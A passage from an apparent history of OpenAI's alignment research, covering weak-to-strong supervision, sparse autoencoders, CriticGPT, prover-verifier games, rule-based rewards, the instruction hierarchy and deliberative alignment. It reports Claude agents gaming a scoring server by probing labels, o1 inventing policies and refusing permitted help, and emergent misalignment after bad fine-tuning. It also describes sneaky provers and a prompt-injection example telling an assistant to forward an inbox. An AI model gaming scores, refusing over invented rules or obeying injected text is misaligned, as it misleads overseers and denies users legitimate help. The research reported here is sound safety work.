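An image experiment partly answers this. The team used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label photographs for a stronger model that had learned from images without seeing any labels. The stronger model reached 64.2%, recovering about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the 74.9% ceiling. Weak supervision can therefore bring out knowledge that a model learned without seeing examples of the task.

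### Replications, and failures on unfamiliar data

OpenAI published code with the paper, but few people took up the problem full-time. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the field had the equivalent of two to 20 full-time researchers.

In 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, replicated the basic effect using a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. It tried 25 language datasets and set aside four on which every model was nearly perfect. The large model beat its supervisor on all of the other 21.

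The improvements did not replicate so well. EleutherAI tried having the large model relabel its own training data, throwing out suspicious labels, and changing the loss in several ways, but none of these consistently helped. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.135). This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, which also showed little benefit from the confidence loss between models of roughly these sizes.

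Researchers found a more serious problem when they changed the data. OpenAI had trained and tested its models on the same kinds of question, but people supervising a superhuman model would often face unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on clean photographs and had it label photographs corrupted in 19 ways. The strong model trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 types of corruption. The researchers got better results by using several weak models and having the strong one learn which to rely on.

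Le and colleagues found a similar weakness in reward models. They trained a strong model on a weak model's judgments of which replies were more helpful or less harmful, then tested it on judgments from a different dataset. In one case, the strong model beat its supervisor by 1.5 percentage points on familiar data but by only 0.5 on unfamiliar data. The confidence loss did not reliably fix this. Keeping the model's internal representations close to their original state usually helped, but one model trained that way still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on a new dataset.

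The strong model's initial training also seems to matter a great deal. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports experiments that used reinforcement learning with very little data, wrong rewards or stand-in rewards. Qwen models, whose initial training had prepared them well for mathematics and science, still learned to solve new problems in those fields. Llama models did not, and they reached correct answers in training through reasoning that didn't justify them, which suggests they were memorising. This fits OpenAI's idea that weak supervision draws out knowledge a model already has, and implies that the method will fail where that knowledge is missing.

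### Why it works at all

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connected the strong model's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor. Their result covers tasks where a model predicts a number and its error is the average squared distance from the truth. Under certain assumptions:

strong model's error ≤ weak model's error − disagreement

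Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the two models' predictions after training. If the weak model's error is 10 and the disagreement is 4, the strong model's error is at most 6. Roughly, if a strong model can represent the truth but not all of its supervisor's mistakes, it will leave out some of those mistakes when it fits the labels as closely as it can.

One of the assumptions was that blending any two functions the strong model could learn gives another function it could learn, which isn't generally true of neural networks. Xu, Yao and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) and still found that disagreement accounts for the expected gain. Their analysis also suggests that more confident predictions can help the strong model, which gives OpenAI's confidence loss some theoretical support.

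Oh, Song and Yun (2025) explain why too much training does harm. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, they analysed a simple pair of image-processing networks and showed that, with plenty of data, the stronger network corrects its supervisor's labels early in training but can get worse later. OpenAI had seen the same pattern. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the supervisor's accuracy and calibration limit what the strong model can achieve.

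Drawing out existing knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, including questions that the supervisor got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the strong model answered 42% of these questions correctly, so it must have learned something from its supervisor, and OpenAI's "ceiling" is not a true upper limit.

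Goel and colleagues also found that the strong model gained more when its mistakes differed from the weak supervisor's. But across 130 language models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. This is a problem for using AI to supervise AI, because a supervisor that makes many of the same mistakes as the strong model can teach it less and is less likely to notice when it goes wrong.

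Theorists have not agreed on one mechanism for weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into three groups: the strong model has more capacity, training constrains it differently, or training stops before it learns all of the weak supervisor's errors. The paper then analyses a simple statistical model in which the student has none of these advantages, and finds that the number of weakly labelled examples matters.

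### Claude tries the problem

In 2026 Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the original paper, returned to the problem in work published by Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

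The agents' best method also worked on tasks they had not practised on. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

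The 97% needs a large qualification because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct labels. Some agents trained many versions of a model and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but even honest agents chose their methods using scores based on the correct labels.

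People supervising a superhuman model would have no such server. EleutherAI had raised the same problem in 2024, arguing that even if a model generalizes as hoped, someone must confirm this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human judgment. The experiment is stronger evidence for the other half of the Superalignment plan, the automated researcher, at least for problems whose results a computer can score.

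### Little sign of use in products

Burns and colleagues called their weak-to-strong generalization methods proofs of concept "rather than practical solutions we recommend deploying today". Their best method failed on the data closest to ChatGPT's training, so the product teams had little reason to adopt it. The clearest exchange was from product to research, as the researchers used ChatGPT's preference data in their experiments.

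Bowen Baker and Sutskever are credited on both this paper and o1. The paper's second author, Pavel Izmailov, had moved from the Superalignment team to work on reasoning, according to a speaker note for OpenAI's *Virtual Event* on the paper. This overlap barely meets the standard for shared staff. Baker and Sutskever had also worked on process supervision, which is much more closely connected to o1. There is no public evidence that the method has been used in a product. OpenAI also had less need of it in 2023, because people could still judge most of what ChatGPT wrote.

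## Looking inside models and checking their work, 2023 to 2024

Besides studying weak supervision, the Superalignment team planned to search for suspicious patterns inside a model and to help people check what it wrote. OpenAI published four main studies on these two subjects. The first came out in May 2023, two months before OpenAI announced the team, and the other three in June and July 2024, after it had disbanded the team.

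### Using GPT-4 to explain GPT-2

A language model contains many neurons, units that each produce a number, called an activation, for every piece of text the model reads. Researchers had usually worked out what a neuron responds to by reading the passages that activated it most. Doing this for every neuron takes too long in a model with billions of parameters.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. Their method had three steps:

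1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then uses only that explanation to guess the neuron's activations on a passage.
3. A program scores the explanation by how closely the guesses follow the real activations, with 1 as a perfect score.

The researchers produced and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the study that the "vast majority" scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote better explanations than weaker models did, but worse ones than people.

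An inaccurate explanation could still score well. One neuron responded to "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every "stop" received a high score. The scoring mostly rewarded explanations for covering the cases where the neuron was active and did little to penalise them for covering cases where it was not. An outside test, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found that even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates. It also found that changing the neurons had little of the effect on GPT-2 that the explanations implied.

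The study was still a real attempt at the last part of OpenAI's 2022 plan, getting AI to do alignment research. It also revived interpretability research at OpenAI, most of which had stopped after Chris Olah left. Olah and Christiano, who had also left years earlier, discussed the project's direction with the researchers, and Anthropic's interpretability team gave feedback. OpenAI later used the same method, with a newer model writing the explanations, to label patterns inside GPT-4o. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used the method in a product.

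### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

Neurons were hard to interpret partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A concept may instead correspond to a pattern across many neurons, which researchers call a feature. A model can represent a huge number of concepts, but only a few are relevant to any one passage. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a short list of active features.

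Leo Gao, who had measured over-optimisation in 2022, led OpenAI's work on the method. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used these two equations:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, and b is a fixed offset that the autoencoder learns. W_enc turns the activations into a strength for each of the possible features. TopK keeps the k strongest and sets the others to zero. W_dec adds up the patterns for the remaining features to give x̂, a reconstruction of the original activations. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂.

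Suppose five features have strengths 0.2, 3.1, 0.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and k is 2. The autoencoder keeps the second and fourth and rebuilds the activations as 3.1 times the second feature's pattern plus 1.4 times the fourth's. Because it can use so few patterns at once, it has to learn patterns that are useful on their own, and people can often recognise these as concepts.

Earlier autoencoders were trained with a penalty on the total strength of all the features. Researchers had to tune this penalty by trial and error, and it made every feature weaker than it should have been. TopK avoids both problems by setting a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once.

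OpenAI trained its largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens (the word fragments a model processes). One feature responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. But many features had no clear pattern, and OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) says there was no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

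The researchers also measured how much the autoencoder missed. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from deleting the activations altogether. Deleting them does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The comparison based on computing power is less misleading, and it means that a dangerous pattern could easily be in the part the autoencoder leaves out. OpenAI thought that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features.

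Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in this field. Gao and colleagues started from a design that Anthropic published in 2023, and they thanked Olah and others at Anthropic for discussions. Willison points out in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that Anthropic had announced a similar result for its Claude 3 Sonnet model a few weeks before OpenAI did. OpenAI's clearest technical advance was leaving fewer features unused. Only 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's autoencoder were ever active in a long stretch of text, compared with 93% of the features in OpenAI's, or about 15 million. The two companies studied different models, so the counts don't show whose features were more meaningful.

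Some researchers doubt that sparse autoencoders are worth the effort. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* presents their case, including the complaint that the method did worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark.

### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

OpenAI gave its best answer to the sceptics a year later, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The paper used a sparse autoencoder to find out why GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with security holes, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in early 2025.

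They first showed that the effect extended beyond code. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 bad answers in a field such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on answers with subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than training on absurd ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, which sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" character.

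To look for a cause, the researchers used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and tested each one by steering, which means adding the feature's pattern to the model's activations as it writes. Ten of them had a strong effect on misbehaviour.

The most powerful feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them behave better. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

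Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its initial training text, including villains. On their account, fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a villain character because a villain is more likely to give such advice, and the villain's other behaviour comes with it. The steering tests are stronger evidence for this account than a correlation would be. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers in Bonn, also supports it, reporting similar features in four models with publicly available weights. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

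The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment, becoming more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test detected misbehaviour once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

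Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on only about 120 examples of secure code brought its misaligned answers down to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice worked almost as well.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case for an auditor. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was easy to provoke, and the fine-tuning had been short. Someone looking for an unknown fault would not know which of 2.1 million features to watch. The researchers tried part of that harder task by ranking features using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features ranked in the top 100. A person could read through 100 features but would still have to work out which ones mattered.

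OpenAI has continued this research. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the opposite change, in which features for a helpful assistant become less active after training on bad advice. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) traced misaligned answers to the features behind them.

The later work also helps show how far interpretability at OpenAI depended on Leike and Sutskever. The 2024 autoencoder paper is weak evidence on this, because the Superalignment team had done much of the work before the two men left, and Gao and colleagues thanked another manager, David Farhi, for supporting them afterwards. In December 2024 Atkinson and Feucht called OpenAI's interpretability team "departed but not forgotten" in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes. But the persona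 study responded to a discovery made in 2025, so Leike and Sutskever can't have planned it. It involved Tom Dupré la Tour, who had worked on the autoencoders, and Dan Mossing, who had worked on the neuron explanations, so enough people had stayed to start something new.

In 2024 OpenAI said it planned to test features for monitoring and steering its leading models. It has not said that any product uses them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), a post on its alignment blog, lists monitoring of internal activations among safety measures but does not specify whether this involves autoencoders. The grade for now is "no public trace".

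### CriticGPT

While the interpretability researchers studied GPT-4's activations, others on the Superalignment team worked on helping people judge its answers. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. It used the same idea as OpenAI's self-critiquing models of 2022, but was trained with RLHF instead of by imitating critiques written by people.

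In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT to critique code. A person who can't find the bugs in a program can't tell whether a critique of it is any good, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, already knowing what a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used PPO to train CriticGPT against it.

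In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name, such as "/safedir2".

Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. However, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes the 63% as a preference for CriticGPT over ordinary ChatGPT. The human reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, though they were sometimes unfamiliar with the software involved.

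CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people did. People who edited its critiques made this mistake less often than CriticGPT but more often than people working alone, and their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's.

The researchers could adjust this trade-off without retraining the model. They had CriticGPT produce 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest total:

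total = reward model's score + w × number of passages criticised

Suppose critique A scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while critique B scores 1.4 and criticises four. If each criticised passage adds w to the score, A wins by 2.2 to 1.8 when w is 0.1, but B wins by 3.4 to 3.0 when w is 0.5. With a larger w, the selected critiques catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of w would be best for training.

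The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly overstates CriticGPT's advantage, since the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. It still suggests that OpenAI's training data contained many errors its labelers had missed.

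The study did not test whether better critiques lead to a better chatbot, because training one model with CriticGPT's help and another without it would have cost too much. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would help, but warned that a critic could also introduce consistent biases, which a model trained on the resulting labels might learn.

### From CriticGPT to a code reviewer

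In June 2024 OpenAI said it was "beginning the work" of bringing models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling, but it has not reported finishing. Eighteen months after that announcement, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had "shaped our methods" but was not suitable for practical use because OpenAI had designed it for simpler tasks.

CriticGPT's successor is a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. CriticGPT was given only short pieces of code, but the new reviewer can read a whole codebase and run programs to test for suspected problems. By October 2025 it was checking every change that OpenAI's own engineers proposed and more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. When it commented, the programmer altered the code about 53% of the time.

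The designers accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They wanted comments with a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, any comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 60% chance of being correct saves an average of 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. With a 20% chance, the average is 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. For checks used in training, Trębacz and colleagues would rather accept more false alarms than miss mistakes, because a missed mistake does more harm there.

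One weakness is that the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code. The reviewer's comments led to changes in 46% of cases when Codex had written the code and 53% when a person had. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's code, but admit that they cannot directly measure whether the model is learning to get past its own checks. They also worry that programmers will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

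The bug-finding tool is documented to use CriticGPT's methods, though not CriticGPT itself, and Maja Trębacz worked on both. This is the clearest case of the Superalignment team's research reaching a product, and OpenAI completed the work without the team's leaders. Customers will pay for a tool that finds bugs, which probably helped.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

The last of the four studies, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tried to make a model's answers easier to check as written, rather than using a critic to help people afterwards. The researchers first trained a GPT-4 model in the ordinary way, rewarding it only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier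 Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had with solutions written before the training.

The remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier that had used about a thousandth as much compute in its initial training. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then tries to convince the verifier, either with correct solutions in its "helpful" role or with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions are added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so it should learn to reject similar ones.

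In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution contained the error 5 × 9 = 36. In a later one, the arithmetic was correct, but Shawna was five times as old as Aliya, which gave 75 for the father's age.

The prover's reward depended on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role:

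- V′, if the solution was convincing (V′ above zero) and suited the role
- −V′, if it was convincing but did not suit the role
- −1, if it was not convincing

The helpful role calls for correct solutions and the sneaky role calls for incorrect ones. The researchers also tried a reward that put following the role ahead of being convincing, but it worked less well. They suspected that the two roles had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

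The game kept about half of the improvement from training only for correct answers, and people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as before training. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost half a legibility tax. They were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check, since nobody had trained the prover on human judgments of clarity.

Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

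The study used only one set of easy problems with known answers, whereas people most need help with problems that have no answer key. The researchers also disclosed design flaws in their test of whether sneaky solutions fooled people.

The game also trained the prover's chain of thought to look convincing, a pressure that OpenAI mostly avoided with o1 two months later. Kirchner and colleagues saw the risk and suggested leaving the reasoning free of this pressure and training a second model to turn it into a readable proof. A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, takes this approach. It trains one model only to be correct and uses a "translator" to rewrite that model's solutions in a form that is easier to check.

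There is no public evidence that OpenAI used prover-verifier games in its products or built on them as it did on CriticGPT. Three of the paper's six authors, Leike, Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda, had left OpenAI by the time it came out, and a fourth, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, later published work on weak supervision at Anthropic.

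## Training written safety rules into products, 2024

While the Superalignment team studied how to supervise future systems, other researchers at OpenAI tried to make its current products follow the company's rules. ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but still translate the question "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. In 2024 OpenAI published three papers on training methods that helped with this, along with the first public draft of its rules. Johannes Heidecke and Alex Beutel are authors on all three papers. Neither Jan Leike nor Sutskever is an author on any of them.

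### Checking refusals with yes-or-no statements

Human ratings were a clumsy way to teach refusals. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes labelers who favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries. A model trained on another set of ratings got a perfect safety score by refusing every request in the test, including the harmless ones, because the labelers had given it too few examples of refusals that deserved a low rating. Fixing such problems often requires new ratings, and old ratings can go out of date whenever the company changes its policy.

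The researchers' alternative was to have a language model check each answer against short statements, such as "Response contains a short apology." For each statement, this grader gives a probability, φ, that it is true. The total reward for an answer is:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful is the score from an ordinary reward model that measures only helpfulness. The weights, w₁ to w_N, set how much each statement counts for or against the answer.

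For example, a model asked for advice on burgling a neighbour's house should refuse briefly, without lecturing. The table gives invented scores for three possible answers, with each statement's weight in brackets.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Apologises (+1) | Refuses (+2) | Judgmental (−2) | Complies (−4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.0 |
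| Refusal that calls the request reprehensible | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Instructions for the burglary | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.6 |

The burglary instructions would score highest on helpfulness alone. With the added terms, they score lowest, and the polite refusal scores well above the rude one. OpenAI then trains the chatbot on the total scores using PPO, the algorithm it had used for InstructGPT.

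The researchers had a model write good, flawed and unacceptable answers to thousands of prompts, then fitted the weights so that each better answer would score at least a point higher than each worse one. The fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop. People had to label only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. When the policy changes, OpenAI can edit the rules instead of commissioning new ratings.

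The idea goes back to GPT-4. In 2022 and 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 classifiers use a written rubric to sort the model's answers into categories, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, or disallowed content. The category determined an extra reward. The 2024 version replaced this multiple-choice question with many narrower ones, because Mu and colleagues had found that language models judge a single specific point more accurately than a whole policy. DeepMind's Sparrow had also used separate rules, but relied on people to label violations. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had used AI feedback, but with broad principles, such as choosing the less harmful response, that left the AI to decide what was harmful.

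The researchers then judged the results themselves, without knowing which model had written which answer.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings added | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards gave the best balance between avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding needless refusals, but the model trained on human ratings was safer. On unsafe prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, it gave unsafe answers 0.2% of the time, compared with about 4% for the model trained with rule-based rewards. OpenAI accepted a few more unsafe answers in return for far fewer needless refusals. Rule-based rewards also need a capable grader. The largest model the researchers tried judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and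 the smallest only 44%.

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the method as "part of our safety stack since our GPT‑4 launch" and names GPT-4o mini as one of the models trained with it. It also warns that handing safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify any biases in the grader.

### Whose instructions come first

An AI assistant that handles email reads text from its developer, its user and anyone who writes to the user. If the model gives all this text equal authority, it may obey a stranger's email telling it to ignore its previous instructions and forward the whole inbox. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

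In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rank its instructions by source. The developer's system message, which sets up the application, comes first, then the user's messages, and then text from websites and tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher ones. For example, a car sales assistant should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but should not agree to sell a car for $1.

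The researchers generated training examples in which lower-ranked instructions either fit with higher-ranked ones or conflicted with them. For instructions that fit, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse where that was impossible. They also used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for writing web text that confused the target model.

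The researchers tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one test, the system message asked for a translation into Spanish, and the user's text ordered the model to output a line of code and nothing else. The ordinary model output the code, while the trained one translated the order into Spanish. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests, with the largest gain in keeping the system message secret. It rose by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract passwords. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than a list of known tricks. Describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well than training.

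The main drawback was that the model refused somewhat more harmless questions about its system message and harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to fix this, but thought powerful attacks would probably still succeed.

Three months later, OpenAI used the method in a product. Its announcement of a small, cheap model, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), called the version for developers "the first model to apply our instruction hierarchy method". Willison (2024) quoted the line the same day and guessed that the protection would still be incomplete.

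The results for o1 that December support him. OpenAI had by then separated its own system messages from those of outside developers, and trained o1 to give priority to its own messages, then the developer's, then the user's. When a user's message conflicted with a developer's, o1 followed the developer's 78% of the time, up from 68% for GPT-4o. The improvement was much larger when the model was acting as a mathematics tutor, with a system message telling it not to give away an answer, and the user tried to trick it into doing so. o1 withheld the answer 95% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o. But o1 was worse than GPT-4o at withholding a forbidden phrase when a developer's message was used to trick it (70% against 82%).

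These gains are useful, but an assistant that follows the wrong instruction in a fifth of direct conflicts is not secure. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that prompt injection now affects nearly every setting where companies deploy language models. It credits OpenAI with the first training-based defence, although Wallace and colleagues cite a slightly earlier method that taught models to ignore every instruction in a user's input.

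### The first Model Spec

Both methods need someone to write the rules. On 8 May 2024 OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec, a document that "specifies how we want our models to behave" (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). The draft set out broad objectives, firm rules, and default behaviour that developers and users could change. It also spelled out the ranking of instructions as a chain of command.

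In *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander explains the chain of command with an imaginary customer service assistant for Pepsi. Pepsi can limit the assistant to Pepsi-related subjects, and customers can choose among those subjects, but neither can make it write erotica if the Spec forbids it. Alexander thought the Spec had received little attention because chatbots don't really need values and most of it dealt with dull borderline cases. He expected it to matter much more once AI systems did a large part of the work in the economy and the military. Whoever was at the top of the chain, whether a company's chief executive or a president, could then have enormous power.

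Publishing the rules also let outsiders tell whether ChatGPT's behavior was a mistake or intended. Refusing a request that the Spec allowed was a training failure, but if the Spec called for the refusal, critics could argue with the rule itself.

When OpenAI revised the Spec in February 2025, it wrote that it had applied the first version in work ranging "from alignment research to serving users across the world", but it did not say there how much the Spec had changed any particular model. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI meant the revision to cover every reason a model should refuse a request. The revision also directed models to let people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions.

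### Teaching o1 the policy itself

RLHF and rule-based rewards use a written policy to produce scores, but the model in training never reads it. It has to work out the rules from thousands of scored examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), written by Melody Guan, introduced a method that teaches a reasoning model the text of the policy and trains it to think about that text before it answers. The training has four steps:

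1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Show it prompts together with the relevant parts of the safety policy, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer. A second model that can read the policy filters out the poor attempts.
3. Delete the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. Since the reasoning still refers to the policy, the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
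4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the answers, with the second model again scoring them against the policy.

The third step trains the written reasoning directly, because that reasoning is part of the fine-tuning data. As Astral Codex Ten explains, OpenAI avoided selecting on the reasoning during reinforcement learning, for the same reason it left the rest of o1's thinking alone.

In OpenAI's main example, a user asks in encoded text how to pay for a pornographic website without the police tracing the payment, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies the trick, reviews the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. No person had to write or label any of the reasoning used in training.

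OpenAI used deliberative alignment on the products it sold. The o1 system card page states that the models "can reason about our safety policies in context" through this method, and the *o3-mini System Card* describes the same approach for the next small model. The o1 card compares o1 with GPT-4o on harmful and harmless requests.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, difficult set: safe answers | 71.3% | 92% |
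| Toxic ChatGPT conversations: safe answers | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmful requests with images: safe answers | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests, standard set: not refused | 91% | 93% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous: not refused | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmless requests with images: not refused | 48% | 96% |

Safety training often improves how a model handles harmful requests at the expense of harmless ones, or the reverse, but o1 did better on both when the requests were text. With images, o1 stopped refusing about half of the harmless requests but became slightly less safe on the harmful ones. The comparison can't show how much of this came from deliberative alignment, because o1 was also more capable and had learned to reason at length.

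A model that recalls rules from memory can also make up rules that don't exist. OpenAI used a monitor to check about 100,000 answers and the reasoning behind them, and it flagged 0.17% as deceptive. In about half of the flagged cases, the model had made up a policy and then withheld information to comply with it. For example, it refused to write a study plan for a user's application to a Chinese university because it decided that doing so would be helping the user cheat. Improving the written policy can't fix these mistakes, because the made-up rules aren't in it.

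### More judgment in the 2026 Spec

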